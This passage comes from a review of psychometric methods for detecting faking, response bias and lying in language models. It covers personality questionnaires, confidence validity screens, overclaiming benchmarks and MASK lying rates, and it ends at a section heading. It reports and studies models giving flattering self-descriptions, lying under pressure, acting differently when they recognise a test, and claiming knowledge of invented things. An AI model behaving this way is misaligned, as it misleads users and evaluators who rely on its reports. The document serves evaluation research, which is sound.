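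Each model saw the same 60 statements in two formats. In the rating format, it judged how accurately each statement described the persona, from 1 to 7. In the paired format, called graded forced choice, it compared two statements on a scale from 1 (the left one is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate). The choice was not strictly forced, because a model could answer 4 if the statements were about equally accurate.

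Okada and colleagues then estimated trait scores with item response theory, which Zickar and Drasgow had used to look for fakers. For ratings, the statistical model assumes that a persona higher on a trait is more likely to give high ratings to statements that express it. For pairs, it assumes that the answer depends on how much better one statement fits the persona than the other. Because this method estimates positions on a common scale, a persona can score high on every trait, which simple scoring of forced-choice tests does not allow.

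The last step was to measure how far the instruction to make a good impression changed the scores. For each persona and trait, the researchers subtracted the honest score from the good-impression score. They then calculated

*d*<sub>z</sub> = average change across the 50 personas / standard deviation of those changes

and reversed the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive number always means a more desirable profile. If the changes average 0.8 and have a standard deviation of 0.4, *d*<sub>z</sub> is 2. This differs from the *d* used for validity scales, which divides by the spread of people's scores. Even a small change produces a large *d*<sub>z</sub> if it is nearly the same for every persona, so readers should be careful when comparing the two.

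Nine models and five traits give 45 results for each format. With ratings, all 45 changes were in the desirable direction and statistically significant, but with matched pairs only 4 were significant. The other 41 changes may not be zero, because with 50 personas and a correction for so many tests, a change needs a *d*<sub>z</sub> of roughly 0.5 to reach significance. Okada and colleagues advise caution above 0.2, and they report that some models still changed by more than a negligible amount.

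The matched pairs also lost some information. When the models answered honestly, scores from ratings usually correlated more strongly with the personas' assigned traits than scores from pairs did. Most models' correlations stayed above 0.50 with pairs, which the researchers count as acceptable, although a correlation of 0.50 means the scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the assigned traits. Part of the loss may come from having fewer answers, since 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Fewer answers also make the scores noisier, which tends to lower *d*<sub>z</sub>, so the design probably exaggerates the benefit of pairs somewhat. The added noise is unlikely to explain most of the benefit, because the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also moved much less with pairs.

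The experiment measures faking on instruction by a model playing an invented person. A model that gives a flattering answer when asked for one is following the prompt, so we can't infer from the result how honest the model is when it answers for itself. The method also doesn't flag an individual set of answers as a validity scale would, because *d*<sub>z</sub> compares answers under two instructions. Okada and colleagues suggest using the same measure where nobody has told the model to fake. One way would be to use the matched pairs in Salecha's comparison of short and long prompts.

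The matching may also fail in other settings, as it can with human job applicants, because it is based on how desirable each statement is for an adult in general. Two of the nine models that took the test also judged the statements' desirability.

Other studies have compared the two formats without asking models to fake. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, found that forced choice distinguished better between models and that its results depended less on how randomly the models picked their words. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters who had to decide how to handle their feelings in 500 situations. It either picked one of three strategies or rated all three. Both formats gave largely the same associations between the characters' traits and their strategies. In both, for instance, more conscientious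 characters were less inclined to express their feelings genuinely. The choice of format may therefore matter less when a model has no instruction or cue to look good, although the study tested only one model and did not match the three options for desirability.

### Do the scores measure anything stable?

Models' questionnaire scores can be misleading for reasons other than flattering answers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with one item per conversation, and compared them with 20,993 people. The questionnaire mixes statements such as "I worry about things", where agreement raises the neuroticism score, with statements such as "I keep my cool", where agreement lowers it. People who agreed with the first kind tended to disagree with the second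 (a correlation of −0.82), but models that gave higher ratings to the first kind also tended to give higher ratings to the second (+0.68).

Meyer and colleagues separate the two influences with a simple calculation. On a scale from 1 to 5, let *W* be a model's average answer to the worry statements and *C* its average answer to the calm ones:

trait = 3 + (*W* − *C*) / 2

directional bias = (*W* + *C*) / 2 − 3

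Suppose a model averages 4.2 on worry and 3.4 on calm. Its trait score is 3.4, slightly above the midpoint, and its bias towards high numbers is 0.8. A questionnaire with only worry statements would give it a neuroticism score of 4.2. One with only calm statements would give it 6 − 3.4, or 2.6. The same model would look very anxious on one questionnaire and fairly calm on the other.

Across the five traits, this bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so the bias wasn't a general habit of agreeing. Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Averaged over all the tests in the study that allowed the comparison, proprietary models showed about half as much bias as openly available ones, but more than twice as much as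 the average person.

These results and those of Salecha and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A model that presents itself as calm agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", so the calculation counts its desirable answers as a trait and not as bias. The percentages also describe differences between models, so they would not reflect a flattering tendency that all models shared. For their main comparison, Meyer and colleagues put each item in a separate conversation, the condition in which Salecha's team found the least flattering answers.

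The bias also defeats a common check on questionnaires, which is whether the answers to a scale's items are consistent with each other. A model that answers "4" to everything is perfectly consistent, but its answers contain no information about the trait. On scales where agreement always or almost always counted in the same direction, the models' values of Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, were between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good. On scales where agreement counted in each direction equally often, alpha fell to around zero or below.

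The order of the questions can change the scores too. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers from at least 25 models. They presented the same questions in 250 random orders and kept each model's earlier questions and answers in the conversation. They also turned off random word choice so that only the order varied. Larger models were more consistent, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points.

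A model that answers "4" in nine question orders out of ten and "5" in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. A trait score averages about nine such questions, which cancels out some of the variation, so the largest models' trait scores probably vary less than this. Smaller models varied more. Salecha's average change of 0.82 points for GPT-4 is too large for variation of this size to explain, but the order of the questions could easily cause a change of 0.1 points.

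Two apparent remedies for the variation in models' answers didn't help. The answers usually varied more when models reasoned in writing first. Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the questions to suit chatbots, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied about as much as before.

The order of the answer options also affects how models answer. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. When the researchers reworded the statements, most models repeated their answers about as often as a group of 150 people did. But many models changed their answers when the options ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" instead of the reverse. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, gave the same answer to only 19 percent of the items on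 the sexism test.

The answers still carry some information. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated tests contained stable information about which model had answered, although identifying a model across languages was harder. But a stable pattern of answers may not measure the trait the questionnaire is named after. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that models' answers did not fall into the five groups that give the Big Five its name. A model's "agreeableness" score may therefore combine largely unrelated answers.

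### Do the scores match behaviour?

Jung and colleagues also compared the questionnaire scores with how the models behaved on ordinary tasks. To measure sexism, they had each model write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men of the same ages and occupations, then counted words linked to gender stereotypes. To measure racism, they asked the models to recommend neighbourhoods to users who differed only in whether they described themselves as Black or white, then checked whether the models recommended more prosperous places to white users. For morality, they asked the models for advice on dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to someone in authority.

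Models that scored lower for sexism or racism on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in the tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if the questionnaires worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote stereotyped letters for women, full of words about warmth and kindness. In the housing task, the larger models in a family tended to show more bias than the smaller ones, although they scored lower for racism. For the parts of the morality test, the correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior in the task were negative or weakly positive.

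The models' scores on different questionnaires did correlate with one another much as people's do. Models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, with a correlation of 0.47. A researcher who only compared the questionnaires with each other would therefore not have noticed a problem.

The evidence that scores fail to predict behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they are inversely related to it. The comparison with tasks covered only 16 models, so chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.5 in either direction. The measure of sexism is also flawed, because its published list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman therefore scores as more stereotyped partly because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". The housing comparison doesn't have this problem, but a different choice of tasks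 might still have given different results.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a mismatch between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour, even with a questionnaire designed for language models. But Tosato and colleagues cite several studies in which the two correlated. The accuracy of a self-description probably depends on the model and on what it is describing, so researchers would have to check each questionnaire against the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

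Jung and colleagues suggest one reason for the mismatch. A statement such as "Women are too easily offended" asks directly for an opinion on a sensitive subject, and safety training teaches models to reject such opinions. A request for a reference letter does not ask for an opinion of this kind. If they are right, the low sexism score is a side effect of training that covered direct questions but not reference letters. It still counts as response distortion, even without anything like an attempt to deceive.

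### Faking or an accurate description?

Psychologists disagree about whether high scores on desirability scales reflect faking or real traits, and the same question is harder to answer for language models. In one approach, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives models statements from human desirability scales, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", and asks whether each is true of them. Few people could truthfully agree with that statement. But developers train chatbots to accept correction, and many chatbots apologise even when they were right, so for them agreeing may be close to accurate.

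The profile that models give without special instructions also partly matches what a company would want from an assistant, which is roughly someone diligent, calm and agreeable but not especially outgoing. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 1.6 human standard deviations above average on conscientiousness, 1.1 above on openness, 0.8 above on agreeableness, 1.1 below on neuroticism, and almost exactly average on extraversion. But when Okada and colleagues asked GPT-5 to make a good impression on behalf of its personas, extraversion rose along with the other desirable traits. This suggests that GPT-5's ordinary profile is not simply the best impression it can give.

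This is only suggestive, because the two studies used different questionnaires and one used personas. The pattern isn't universal, since Tosato and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on extraversion as well. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also concludes that training appears to encourage socially desirable styles of answering, but it didn't compare the answers with behaviour outside the questionnaire.

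A desirable profile could come from at least four sources, and they predict different results.

| Source of the desirable profile | Without signs of a test | With an equal number of reversed statements | In ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faking for the test | Less desirable answers | Still desirable | Behaviour is worse than the answers claim |
| Accurate description of trained behaviour | Same answers | Still desirable | Behaviour matches the answers |
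| Inaccurate description learned in training | Same answers | Still desirable | Behaviour does not match the answers |
| Preference for one end of the scale | Same answers | Desirable profile largely disappears | No consistent relation |

The third source has a rough human counterpart in what Paulhus called self-deception. Jung and colleagues did not vary the signs that a model was being tested, so their results fit either the first or the third row. Salecha's results fit the first row best, and the fourth may also contribute, but that team did not compare the models' answers with their behaviour. None of the studies described here applied all three checks to the same models and traits.

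Even a model that gave more desirable answers when it recognised a test would not necessarily be faking. Chatbots adapt to context in general, and text that looks like a formal questionnaire may prompt a more polished style, just as a request for a poem prompts verse. To show strategic dishonesty, researchers would also need the kind of evidence about the model's objective that Shi and colleagues ask for.

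A stronger experiment would start with models whose behaviour is known. Researchers could train one copy of a model to work carelessly and another to work carefully, confirm the difference on ordinary tasks, and then ask both how conscientious they are, once in a single question and once in a recognisable questionnaire. If the careless copy described itself accurately in answer to the single question but claimed to be careful on the questionnaire, the test would be distorting its answers. If it claimed to be careful both times, removing the signs of a test would not correct its self-description.

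## Can a validity screen test a model's stated confidence?

Researchers can seldom check a model's description of its own character against a known truth. Its stated confidence in an answer is easier to check, because they can ask questions whose answers they already know. A company might also use stated confidence to decide which answers to show users and which to pass to a person, but this helps only if the model tends to be less sure when it is wrong.

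In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) built a screen that checks for this before anyone calculates finer statistics. The screen is the most literal transfer of MMPI-3 and PAI practice to language models, and its indices have the same names as MMPI-3 scales. The paper's November 2026 version corrects serious errors in the first and replaces two companion papers.

### Three indices from one table

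A model answers questions that have an answer key and, after each answer, chooses whether to keep or withdraw that answer. The researcher sets aside any questions the model declined to answer and counts the rest in a two-by-two table, by whether the answer was right or wrong and whether it was kept or withdrawn. In an invented example, a model answers 500 questions and gets 440 right.

| | Correct | Wrong |
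|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | *a* = 396 | *b* = 48 |
| **Withdrawn** | *c* = 44 | *d* = 12 |

The screen's three main indices are

L = *b* / (*b* + *d*) = 48 / 60 = 0.80

Fp = *c* / (*a* + *c*) = 44 / 440 = 0.10

RBS = Fp − (1 − L) = 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10

L is the share of wrong answers the model kept, and Fp is the share of correct answers it withdrew. RBS is the withdrawal rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, so it should be negative. This model withdraws wrong answers twice as often as correct ones, but discarding every withdrawn answer would raise accuracy only from 88 to 89 percent.

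An L of 0.95 or more suggests blanket confidence, in which the model keeps nearly every answer. An Fp of 0.50 or more means that the model withdraws most of its correct answers. An RBS above zero means that the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. A summary statistic such as AUROC would be 0.5 both for a model that keeps every answer and for one that withdraws every answer, but L and Fp distinguish the two.

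When a model makes few errors, an index can cross its threshold by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers in Cacioli's test, which gives an L of 0.96, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate extends down to 0.80. The screen therefore classes a model as Invalid for blanket confidence only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.90, and as Indeterminate if L is high but the interval is too wide. To be classed as Invalid, a model that keeps every wrong answer must make at least 35 errors, and one that keeps 95 percent of them must make 139. A model that is right 95 percent of the time would need about 700 questions to make 35 errors and about 2,800 to make 139.

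An earlier version of the screen classed a model as Valid whenever it triggered no warning, so it passed some models that responded at random. A model that kept 80 percent of its answers at random would have an L of about 0.80 and an Fp of about 0.20. Its RBS would be near zero and fall slightly below zero about half the time, so in simulations the screen passed about half of such models. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), one of the papers since replaced, counted this as a correct result. The screen used the MMPI's ideas about over-reporting and under-reporting but had no equivalent of VRIN, the scale that detects random answering.

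A model is now Valid only if the whole confidence interval for RBS lies below zero. Under this rule, 2 to 4 percent of the simulated random answerers passed. The model in the example passes narrowly, with an interval from about −0.22 to −0.01. If the proportions were the same but there were half as many questions, the interval would include zero and the verdict would be Indeterminate.

### Verdicts on 20 models

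Cacioli applied the screen to 20 models that had answered 452 two-option questions on subjects such as attention, learning and social cognition. It classified 15 as Valid, 4 as Indeterminate and 1 as Invalid. The table shows the five that did not pass and, for comparison, the Valid model with the most negative RBS.

| Model | Errors | L | Fp | RBS | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | Too few errors | 0.95 | Too few errors | Invalid |
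| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.002 | Indeterminate |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 27 | 0.96 | 0.01 | −0.03 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 0.91 | 0.03 | −0.06 | Indeterminate |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.11 | Indeterminate |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 0.40 | 0.19 | −0.40 | Valid |

DeepSeek-R1 kept only 24 of its 452 answers, all of them correct. Its confidence was therefore not misleading, but it was useless as a filter because the model withdrew 95 percent of its correct answers along with all six of its errors.

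Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen model instead kept almost everything. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano showed neither pattern, but their withdrawals were not detectably related to their errors.

A standard significance test of whether confidence tracks correctness would have picked out the same five models, since the screen now includes such a test. The screen also identifies the kind of failure, which suggests what to do next. For example, a researcher might ask DeepSeek-R1 for its confidence in another way, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro would first need to collect more errors.

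Many of the verdicts depend on which questions are included. Cacioli reran the screen on 1,000 random halves of each model's questions, and only 6 of the 20 models received their original verdict in at least 90 percent of the reruns. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that narrowly passed on the full set, received its original verdict in only 27 percent. Cacioli also set several of the screen's rules after seeing these answers, and has not yet tested the rules on new keep-or-withdraw data. The verdicts describe how these models did on these questions, but can't yet show how well the screen works in general.

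### How declined answers became confident errors

A scoring mistake originally made DeepSeek-R1 look far worse. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), another of the replaced papers, described the model's confidence as catastrophically inverted, meaning that it was highest when the model was wrong. This was the most dramatic result of the early work.

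The test originally included 72 more questions requiring free-text answers. DeepSeek-R1 declined 71 of them. When a model declined, the software filled in a default response of keeping the answer and betting that it was correct. The grading program then marked the missing answer wrong. The results therefore showed 71 confident errors on questions DeepSeek-R1 had declined, while it withdrew most of its correct answers on the other questions.

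The free-text questions were also poorly graded. The grading compared strings of characters, so it rejected "H₂O" when the key had "H2O". Of the 168 answers it marked wrong across all the models, 83 were correct. The November version leaves these questions out of its main analysis.

The one remaining hint of inversion is that DeepSeek-R1 bet on five of its six real errors but on only 39 percent of its correct answers. Six errors are too few to conclude much from.

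*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), a collection of confidence ratings from 33 models, had a similar problem. When a program could not find a rating in a model's output, it inserted 50. It did this 980 times out of 1,500 for OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, and the model's confidence seemed almost unrelated to its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.53. On the 518 genuine ratings, the AUROC was 0.80. Psychologists avoid this mistake by counting blank answers separately before they score the MMPI, and the screen now starts the same way.

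### Confidence that is always high

Most researchers ask a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, rather than to choose between keeping and withdrawing its answer. These numbers cluster near the top of the scale, a pattern called saturation. The median model in the atlas gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91 percent of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects.

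To apply the screen, a researcher must choose a cut point above which a model's stated confidence counts as high. Suppose a model usually gives 98 when it is right and 90 when it is wrong. With a cut point of 50, every answer counts as confident, and the screen reports blanket confidence. With a cut point of 95, the same numbers separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Cacioli found that the screen's verdicts on real models depended on the cut point in this way.

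| Data | Cut point of 50 | Cut point of 90 or 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 models, up to 1,500 MMLU questions each | 24 Invalid | 28 or 29 Valid |
| 20 models, a separate sample of 500 MMLU questions | 9 Invalid, 7 Indeterminate | 14 or 15 Valid |
| 110 combinations of older models and benchmarks | 94 Invalid | About half Valid |

A system told to reject answers with a confidence below 50 would therefore reject almost nothing. A Valid verdict at a cut point near the top of the scale isn't strong evidence of a useful signal either. Gemma 3 12B passed at a cut point of 95, although its AUROC was 0.505, barely better than chance. Trying several cut points also makes a worthless signal more likely to pass, so Cacioli recommends choosing one in advance, ideally the one the finished system will use.

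This makes an April 2026 study of small models harder to interpret. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95 or more on 91.7 percent of the questions, and two never gave a number below 50. The screen classed all seven as Invalid.

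That study used the earlier protocol and a cut point of 50, which makes an Invalid verdict likely for any model that stays near the top of the scale. The AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the few lower ratings carried some information, and some of the models might have passed at a higher cut point. But changing the cut point wouldn't reduce the saturation, and a system that receives nearly the same number for almost every answer has little to act on.

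Changing the scale may help somewhat. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models favour a few round numbers, and that a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings than one from 0 to 100. Starting the scale at 60 made little difference, as the models' ratings stayed near the top. The April study also tried ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With that prompt, five of the seven models answered fewer than 5 percent of the questions correctly, perhaps because the instructions were mostly about rating an answer and barely mentioned giving one.

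### Does a verdict carry over?

The verdicts from the keep-or-withdraw questions did not predict how informative the same models' numerical ratings were. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking, which had failed or could not be certified, gave informative ratings on MMLU, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.77. Three Gemma 3 models that had passed gave ratings with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. Across all 20 models, the correlation between the two results was −0.07.

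Noise in the MMLU ratings can't explain this, because the models' AUROCs on two samples of MMLU questions correlated at 0.88. But the keep-or-withdraw results were less stable, and the two tests used different questions as well as different formats, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the format alone. A researcher would have to repeat the screen for each new combination of task and format.

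Results can also differ by subject. In Cacioli's atlas, confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong answers best on applied and professional questions (an average AUROC of 0.75) and worst on formal reasoning and natural science (both about 0.66). Within a single model, the differences between subjects were mostly too unreliable to interpret.

A model can score better by answering more questions correctly, without becoming less confident when it is wrong. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored much higher than Gemma 3 27B, mainly because it correctly answered 83 percent of the questions that the older model had confidently got wrong. On the questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was still 91. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 in a different way. On the questions that Opus 4.1 had confidently got wrong and Opus 4.5 also got wrong, average confidence fell from 89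 to 81.

### What the clinical names conceal

The screen checks validity first, as clinicians do, but its indices have much less in common with the clinical scales whose names they share.

| Name | What the MMPI-3 scale counts | What the screen measures |
|---|---|---|
| L | Claims of uncommon virtues | Share of wrong answers kept |
| Fp | Answers rare among psychiatric patients | Share of correct answers withdrawn |
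| RBS | Answers typical of people who failed effort tests | Difference between two withdrawal rates |
| TRIN | Same answer to statements with opposite meanings | Share of the more common response |

The screen needs an answer key rather than norms like those of the MMPI-3 scales, so it doesn't matter that there is no agreed population of honest models. A personality test has no answer key, because a psychologist can't look up whether someone really worries a lot. The screen is therefore closer to an ordinary accuracy test than to a validity scale. Cacioli acknowledges that the statistics are standard ones under new names and that the comparison concerns only the structure of the data.

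Needing an answer key also limits the screen's usefulness, because a researcher who has the key already knows which answers are wrong. The screen would be more useful if confidence that is informative on those questions were also informative on questions where nobody knows the answer, but the poor agreement between formats and tasks makes this less likely.

The screen also does not detect intent. If 10 of the 48 wrong answers that the example model kept were deliberate falsehoods, the table would look the same and the model would still pass. Another model might give every answer a confidence of 100 because its training never rewarded doubt, and it would fail without trying to mislead.

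It is unclear whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The ratings predicted that choice substantially better than they predicted correctness. A confidence rating may partly describe what the model will do next, so it could be accurate about something other than what the researcher asked.

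### Claims to know invented things

The overclaiming technique could add an answer key, which the screen lacks, because any claim to know an invented item is false. The technique measures claims of knowledge rather than ratings of confidence, and *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* found only a medium-sized correlation between the two in people. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, used 150 items, of which 30 were invented. Their measure of exaggeration stayed valid even when they warned people about the invented items or told them to fake.

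*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt to give the human questionnaire to a GPT model. The model made no false claims in the first two sessions, so the researchers stopped using the measure.

Newer tests show that the wording of a question makes a large difference. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a text collection of more than two trillion tokens. They asked models either whether a thing existed or for some fact about it, such as its meaning or date. The table shows how often five of the 21 models treated invented terms as real.

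| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what the term means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning setting | 4% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

A questionnaire that only asked about familiarity could easily miss this behaviour, which may be why the 2023 attempt found nothing. Bigger models were not reliably better. For example, Llama 3 70B explained 51 percent of the invented terms, about twice as many as the 8B version.

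These percentages count only false alarms, and a model could lower them by refusing more questions overall. Suppose model A answers questions about 95 percent of real terms and 30 percent of invented ones, while model B answers 70 and 5 percent. By the signal detection formulas, both have an accuracy of 2.2, but A has a bias of +0.6 and B a bias of −0.6. B makes far fewer false claims only because it is more cautious, which also leads it to refuse questions about many real terms. Jung and Gonen did not calculate these scores, but they checked for the same problem by asking about common real terms and names. Most models declined questions about invented ones far more often. The models with the fewest false claims, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more questions about real things.

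Some of the invented terms could plausibly mean something. One is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a model could reasonably explain the term as skin inflammation that the drug causes, but the benchmark would count that explanation as a false claim. A model that searches the web may also avoid making a false claim because it finds no results for the term, in which case we learn little about how it would answer without searching.

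BullshitBench, a test described by the model-comparison website Arena, consists of 100 nonsensical questions that use real terms, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Across 88 models and settings, the share of questions that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 91 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) instead plants invented experts and concepts, such as a professor at a non-existent institute in Zurich.

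Overclaiming tests therefore catch false claims of knowledge that a confidence screen could miss, but they do not show why a model made those claims. Jung and Gonen found that models treated invented things much as they treated rare real ones. The rates at which models declined to answer about invented and rare things had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for invented and common things. This fits the explanation that models guess when they don't know the answer.

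The GPT-OSS result is harder to explain by ignorance alone. If both questions covered the same terms, the model explained about half of them even though it did not accept them as real when asked directly. It may have had information that the terms were doubtful and failed to use it, or it may have answered as if the user were right that they existed. In either case, the evidence is the conflict between the two answers, which a confidence rating on one of them would not reveal.

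## Can contradictory answers expose evasion, sycophancy and lying?

Researchers can produce conflicts like the one between GPT-OSS's two answers about invented terms almost at will with a language model. A psychologist has to put both halves of a contradictory pair into one questionnaire, where an attentive faker can spot them and answer them consistently. A person who retakes the test a week later may remember the first time. A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the software supplies it. A researcher can therefore ask the same question in any number of new conversations, mention in only some of them that a sale depends on the answer, and compare the replies.

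The inconsistency scales VRIN and TRIN catch people who ignore the questions, but careful liars pass them. With a model, a researcher can give one copy a reason to lie and withhold it from another, so a contradiction between their answers may point to a lie.

### Contradictions without any pressure

Two copies can also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with honesty.

| What differs between the two prompts | What can change the answer |
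|---|---|
| Nothing | Random word choice |
| The wording of the question | Random word choice and sensitivity to wording |
| Only the incentive, such as what the user hopes to hear | Random word choice and the incentive |

Repeating or paraphrasing a question therefore measures noise, and a researcher needs that measurement before she can interpret the effect of an incentive.

Even the best models contradict themselves by mistake often enough to matter. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeats and close variants of a question, they averaged 86 percent, though nobody had given them a reason to deceive. Small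 error rates add up. A model that errs at random on 3 percent of its attempts gets four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer contradictions.

Very consistent answers aren't evidence of honesty either. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with human survey respondents. On one set of questions about values, people gave matching answers to different wordings about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models did so 100 percent of the time. The ninth, Scout, repeated its answers to identical questions about 93 percent of the time but contradicted itself on opposing personality items about 21 percent of the time.

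### How MASK looks for lies

Ren and colleagues built MASK, a benchmark with 1,000 public scenarios and 500 private ones, to separate honesty from accuracy. It compares a model's answers with and without pressure. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the web page for the private set, describes the procedure in detail. One of its sample questions is whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. Suppose a scenario casts the model as the zoo's publicity assistant, and a visitor asks whether her children will see one.

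1. The researcher asks the neutral question three times. If the answers agree, she asks two related questions once each. The model counts as having a belief only if all five answers fit together.
2. She gives the model the scenario once and records its reply to the visitor.
3. Another language model works out what the belief and the reply each imply about the mammoths, and a program compares the two. If they conflict, the reply counts as a lie. If they match, it counts as honest. If the reply commits to nothing, or the model had no stable belief, the program files the case under "evade".
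4. The researcher separately compares the belief with the true answer, which gives the model's accuracy.

In 27 percent of the private scenarios, the system prompt itself supplies the facts, so there is no need to ask for a belief.

The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so evasive replies raise it. About 25 to 35 percent of cases are classed as "evade", depending on the model. Suppose a model has an honesty score of 60 percent and an evade share of 30 percent. It lied in 40 percent of cases and told the truth in only 30 percent, so it lied in more than half of the cases where it gave a definite answer. When a reader raised this problem, Ren and colleagues replied that they had also calculated a version without the no-belief cases, but had kept the original as their main score because the alternative would judge different models on different examples.

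The table gives lying rates on the private scenarios for some of the models that Scale Labs tested.

| Model | Lying rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 28% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 44% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 53% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 57% |

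Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied less when it reasoned before answering, but OpenAI's o3-mini lied about as often at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises another study in the MASK format, which also found that neither larger size nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty, and that model families differed widely. The original MASK paper reports a negative correlation between training computation and honesty, but it weakens when Ren and colleagues define the score in other ways, and they are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

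None of these rates estimates how often a model lies to ordinary users. Contributors wrote the scenarios specifically to get seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to lie. In most categories, 15 to 25 percent of the prompts also ask outright for a falsehood, as do about half of the prompts that request disinformation.

Results from 2026 still vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of around 45 percent for the coding model Code World Model, compared with 88 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a lying rate of 27 percent on a modified version of MASK, down from 43 percent for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives rates of 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5 and 1.9 percent for Grok 4.6. But xAI had also changed the grading for these two models so that obvious role-play no longer counted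 as lying, so the fall from 27 percent to under 2 percent reflects changes in both the models and the grading.

Noise matters more at such low rates. A model that answers "no" to a neutral question nine times out of ten will give three matching answers about 73 percent of the time, and so may pass the first belief check. Its next answer still has a one in ten chance of being "yes". The two related questions should catch some of these cases. The noise they miss could account for much of a lying rate of 1 or 2 percent, though it can't explain a rate of 40 percent.

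### Is a contradiction under pressure a lie?

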